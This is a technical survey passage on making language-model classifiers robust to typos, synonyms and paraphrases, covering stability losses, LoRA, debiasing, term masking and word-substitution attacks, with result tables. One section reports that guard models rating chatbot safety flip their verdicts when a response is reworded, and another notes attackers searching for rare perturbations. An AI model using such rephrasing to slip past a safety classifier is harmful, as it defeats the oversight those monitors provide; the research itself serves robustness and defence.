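Most of the text experiments so far used BERT or smaller networks with a classifier head. A large language model can classify text without such a head. It predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from the preceding tokens, so a user can give it a review, ask whether the review is positive or negative, and read the answer from its output. Its predicted probabilities cover a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens instead of a few classes.

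### Stability terms for label words and whole answers

If the answer is a single word, the simplest solution is to apply softmax to only the logits of the label words, such as "positive" and "negative". The stability term remains λ · D(p, q).

Comparing only the probabilities of the label words can hide a large change in the model's output. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.45, "negative" 0.05 and all other tokens 0.50, and a word substitution changes these to 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. Rescaled to sum to 1, the label probabilities go from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.40), as in the running example, and the forward KL is 0.226. Over the whole vocabulary it is at least 0.62. The additional change matters if the model has stopped answering the question, but not if it now prefers a synonym such as "favourable".

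For an answer of T tokens, the stability term averages the distance over positions:

λ · (1/T) Σ_j D(p_j, q_j)

where p_j and q_j are the vocabulary distributions for token j, given the clean and the perturbed input. During training, the model normally sees the earlier tokens of the correct answer in both cases, which keeps the positions aligned. In use it sees its own earlier tokens, so one changed word can alter everything after it, and the term doesn't measure that. Averaging also dilutes local changes. If one token out of 20 carries the label and its Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.063, while the others don't move, the average is only 0.003.

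The instruction can vary too, but the classifier's operator usually writes it and an attacker supplies only the text, so most changes to it are harmless.

Fine-tuning every weight of such a model takes a lot of memory, so people often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BAᵀ

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B and A with eight columns each have 65,536 weights in total, 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. The stability term stays the same, but its gradient updates only A and B. LoRA usually leaves the word vectors frozen. This may weaken the defense against synonyms, because much of ASCC-defense's protection on IMDB seemed to come from word vectors that training had rearranged.

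### Voice commands

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, a model with 7 billion weights, to interpret commands to a voice assistant. For "wake me up at five am this week", the model writes out the intent (setting an alarm) and a "slot" label for each word, such as "time" for "five" and "am".

Their loss is a weighted sum of the clean loss, the true-label loss on a perturbed command, and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence per token. The perturbations are random WordNet synonyms for up to three words, phrases that sound alike ("give me more lite" becomes "give mi moore lite"), and paraphrases. A paraphrase can change the length of the answer, so for paraphrases they average each answer's distributions over all positions before comparing them. This loses the order of the tokens, so a model that confidently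 swapped the labels of "today" and "ten am" would get a divergence of zero.

On MASSIVE, a collection of voice commands, replacing words with random synonyms cut LLaMA's intent accuracy from 89.2% to 76.8%. A BERT-based classifier fell from 90.4% to 78.3%, so LLaMA was no more robust despite being much larger. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that LLaMA lost under each perturbation, so lower is better.

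| Added to the clean loss | Synonyms, intent | Synonyms, slots | Sound-alikes, intent | Paraphrases, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.9 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| Stability term | 12.1 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| True-label loss | 5.6 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| Both | 3.7 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 3.7 |

This is one of the few text experiments that vary the loss while keeping the perturbations the same. The stability term helped little on its own, and training on the perturbed commands with their true labels helped far more. Adding the stability term to training with those labels still helped, especially for slot filling when synonyms replaced words, unlike in Liu and colleagues' test with misspellings. Part of that gain may come from tuning, since Qiang and colleagues tuned the loss weights for each dataset and the full loss has the most weights.

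More labelled data could provide much of the stability term's benefit. With about ten times as many perturbed commands and no stability term, synonyms reduced intent accuracy by 4.0%, close to the 3.7% for the full method. None of the perturbations were found by searching for ones that cause errors.

### Perturbing the input and the weights together

FragileFlow, from Li and colleagues, compares the clean prediction with one that a slightly different model makes for a perturbed text:

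KL(p(x; w) ‖ p(x′; w̃))

Here w stands for the trainable weights and w̃ for a randomly altered copy. Training holds the clean prediction constant. The method uses altered weights because its underlying theory bounds the average error of many models with nearby weights. The bound applies to the single model in use only if small changes to the weights barely change its logits.

A second penalty depends on the margin. For each correct option and each wrong one, it averages the probability that the wrong option receives on perturbed questions, and gives each question the weight

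1 / (1 + exp((Δ − γ)/κ))

where Δ is the correct option's lead in logits, γ is a safety buffer, and κ sets how gradually the weight falls. Take γ = 1 and κ = 0.5. The reworded film review, with probabilities of (0.60, 0.40), has a lead of 0.4 and a weight of 0.77, so it contributes 0.31. A review at (0.90, 0.10) has a lead of 2.2 and contributes 0.008. A plain KL term lacks this focus on predictions that are close to changing. The penalty is the largest singular value of the resulting matrix, which is high when several correct options lose probability to the same wrong ones.

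Li and colleagues tested three models on multiple-choice questions with typos, distracting additions or a changed format. They added FragileFlow to augmentation with true labels, to SMART, and to R3F, which penalises the symmetrised KL divergence under random noise on the word vectors. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on perturbed questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, without and with FragileFlow. Each figure covers only the questions whose correct option was the one the model handled worst.

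| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| Augmentation | 38.6 → 38.3 | 63.8 → 68.6 | 61.2 → 66.0 |
| R3F | 26.4 → 28.1 | 47.9 → 48.8 | 50.7 → 51.2 |
| SMART | 22.0 → 27.7 | 50.2 → 52.7 | 26.7 → 36.1 |

On ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a second question set, FragileFlow raised this accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, but most gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. Augmentation beat SMART and R3F every time, and SMART roughly halved Mistral's accuracy. SMART and R3F train on small changes to word vectors, which are a poor match for typos and distracting text. FragileFlow's second penalty uses perturbed questions with their correct answers, so its gains over SMART and R3F may come more from those answers than from stability. In an ablation, however, the larger gains in this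 accuracy appeared only when training included the stability term.

The tests contained no synonym swaps and no search for harmful changes.

### Where in an answer the change occurs

A long answer can stay nearly the same overall and still get one crucial fact wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, address this with S²R², a method for LoRA-tuned models that splits each answer into segments at punctuation marks. It represents a segment by the average of its hidden vectors, matches the segments of the clean and perturbed answers by optimal transport, and measures how far each one has drifted. With drifts d₁ to d_U, the loss is

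(1/U) Σ d_u + (1/β) ln Σ exp(β d_u)

The second part is a smooth version of the maximum. If four segments have a drift of 0.02 and the fifth 0.60, the average is only 0.14, but with β = 10 the second part is 0.60. Another term discourages large LoRA corrections in the layers that control attention, on the grounds that these can amplify a perturbation.

The experiments use summaries rather than class labels, but a classifier that writes a justification before its verdict has the same problem. The table shows how much the meaning of a summary changed when random synonyms replaced words in the source article, measured as 1 minus BERTScore, an automatic similarity score, so lower is better.

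| Model and articles | R3F | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.480 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| BART, XSum news | 0.291 | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| T5, PubMed | 0.331 | 0.374 | 0.117 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.267 |

S²R² was clearly better only with T5, where synonyms also cut its overlap with the reference summaries by 16%, compared with 3% for R3F and less than 1% for SMART. Its summaries resembled each other more but matched the references less. This may mean that they were consistently worse, or only that they used different words. S²R² did better on unfamiliar material. When BART was trained on news and summarised PubMed articles, the average change in meaning over typos, synonyms and paraphrases was 0.19 with S²R² and 0.33 with SMART. These perturbations were all random.

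### Correcting an average shift

Random changes to a prompt can push a model's logits in a consistent direction. Suppose a favourable review has a logit gap of +1.5 and an unfavourable one has a gap of −1.5, and typos lower both by 2 on average. The favourable review ends up at −0.5 and gets the wrong label. Adding 2 to every gap corrects this error but mislabels the unfavourable review when it has no typos, because its gap rises from −1.5 to +0.5.

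Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call such corrections debiasing. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − φ, none of m texts has an output that moves further than

C + cL √(2n ln(2m/φ))

where C is the largest average shift, c is the most that each of the n input numbers can change, and L is the Lipschitz constant. They argue that a smooth network isn't enough when C is large. That is true only up to a point, because the average shift can't exceed cL√n, so a small enough L would limit C as well. But making a large model that smooth would require retraining it, whereas debiasing only subtracts an estimate of the shift. The better of their two versions predicts the shift from the model's internal features by linear regression. It needs pairs of clean and perturbed prompts but no labels.

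Zhou and colleagues used nine classification tasks in which the model's first token gives the answer. The perturbations changed the prompt's format or added typos, markup or unusual Unicode characters. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) in per cent, averaged over tasks.

| Model and perturbation | Accuracy lost to perturbation | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
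|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, format | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, format | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, format | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B, text | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

The study kept only tasks on which perturbation noticeably reduced performance, so the losses overstate how fragile these models are in general. For Llama and Olmo under text perturbations, debiasing considerably reduces performance on clean prompts, so it makes sense there only if many prompts contain errors. LoRA training with true labels was also effective, and debiasing could improve it further.

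Debiasing also raised the share of prompts with a certificate, but these certificates cover only random perturbations. Debiasing subtracts the average shift and leaves the variation around it, so an attacker would search for the rare perturbations that still cause errors.

### Replacing medical terms

Hiding certain words during training can also make a classifier ignore them. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) classifies medical articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. The classifier is an encoder like BERT rather than a large language model, but the task is a useful test because the disease or drug under study shouldn't affect the label. For example, replacing "colorectal cancer" with "bladder cancer" changes the meaning of an abstract but not its publication type.

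They compared two strategies, masking and domain-adversarial training. Masking replaces the medical terms in half of the training articles with markers for their category. Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier that predicts an article's topic, and trains the shared network to make that prediction fail. Despite the word "adversarial", this method does not involve attacking the text.

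In the tests, they replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the eligible terms with synonyms or with other terms of the same category. At 30% with synonyms, the methods scored about the same. As the share rose, masking held up better than ordinary training, above all when other terms replaced the originals. The hardest test replaced every term in this way and also randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words:

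| Training | F1, clean | F1, hardest test | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking accounts for nearly all the improvement, and neither strategy lowered the score on clean articles. Masking the terms in every training article was worse than masking them in half, with F1 scores of 0.661 on clean text and 0.591 in the hardest test, so an article's topic evidently carries some information about the type of study. Ming and colleagues report the lost labels as an "attack success rate", but the replacements were not chosen to fool the classifier.

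### Safety classifiers under paraphrase

Guard models are language models that judge whether a chatbot's response is safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that guard models' scores can depend heavily on phrasing. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

One study tested six guard models on responses and on paraphrases of them written by a language model. It counted a response as flipped if any of its paraphrases got the opposite label. To reduce flips, it fine-tuned the models with LoRA to minimize the average distance between each paraphrase's score and a common target for the group. This loss doesn't use true labels, so it doesn't stop a model from giving everything the same score.

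Using the group's mean as the target almost eliminated flips among the larger models' confidently safe responses, but scores drifted upwards until some models no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos instead use a low percentile of the scores when a few paraphrases look unusually safe, a high one when a few look unusually unsafe, and the 40th percentile otherwise. The table shows the results with this target, in per cent.

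| Guard model | Flips among confidently unsafe responses, before | Average flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard, 8 billion weights | 50.0 | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| LLaMA Guard, 1 billion | 75.0 | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 60.0 | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 35.7 | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 38.9 | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
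| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53.1 | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

The averages give equal weight to the groups of confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe responses. Before training, fewer than 1% of the confidently safe responses flipped, so the averages overstate how often most users would see a flip. Rates such as 50.0% and 75.0% suggest that the unsafe groups were small.

In styles that training hadn't included, such as legal language or pirate talk, the flip rate for responses confidently classified as unsafe fell for all six models. The rate for responses confidently classified as safe rose for three models, including the larger Granite Guardian, where it went from 18.9% to 26.9%.

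Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. For example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a more innocent request. LLaMA Guard scored them 0.21 and 0.90 before training and 0.12 and 0.44 after, so training shrank a difference that may have been justified.

Rescaling the logits with a temperature also cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous responses from 50% to 3%, but only by moving responses from one confidence group to another, since rescaling changes no decisions. The study covers natural paraphrases and leaves attacks to future work.

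### Whether larger models resist on their own

Size alone doesn't reliably protect a classifier from attacks that replace words with synonyms. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* tested TextFooler and A2T on classifiers that detect biased text, each fine-tuned on 600 examples. The table shows the average success rate of the two attacks for five of the paper's ten models. A lower rate means a more robust model.

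| Model | Weights | Hate speech | Political bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 49.0% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 36.0% | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-2-XL, LoRA | 1.5 billion | 44.8% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemma, LoRA | 2 billion | 42.6% | 67.7% | 57.5% |
| Phi-2, LoRA | 2.7 billion | 39.6% | 59.1% | 51.4% |

The three largest models resisted word substitutions better than BERT on hate speech but worse on the other two tasks. Only these three were fine-tuned with LoRA, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the training method. All three are small by current standards.

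Studies of harmless variation cover larger models, and their results are mixed. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 language models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and found that changing the wording lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. Larger models lost more accuracy (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84), perhaps partly because they had more correct answers to lose. The relationship with size differed on other tasks. *Brittlebench* (2026) also concludes that scale doesn't fully remove sensitivity to surface noise, but it found that paraphrases by a language model did little harm and sometimes helped, perhaps because they put questions into more standard language.

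Misspellings still make strong models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters lowered the accuracy of models with 70 billion weights by 13 points on mathematical word problems, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed stable. Simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points in its reasoning mode, 1.6 times the drop with reasoning switched off. These losses are weak evidence about the effect of synonym swaps, because a misspelling breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a synonym is a familiar word.

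*JevAdvBench* (2026) provides the best sign of progress against synonym substitution. It tested Jev, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions, and found that synonym swaps and older search-based attacks hardly affected the model. The benchmark therefore focuses on attacks in which the attacker writes the description of the situation that the model has to judge. The robustness result covers only one model and doesn't separate the effect of scale from that of Jev's training.
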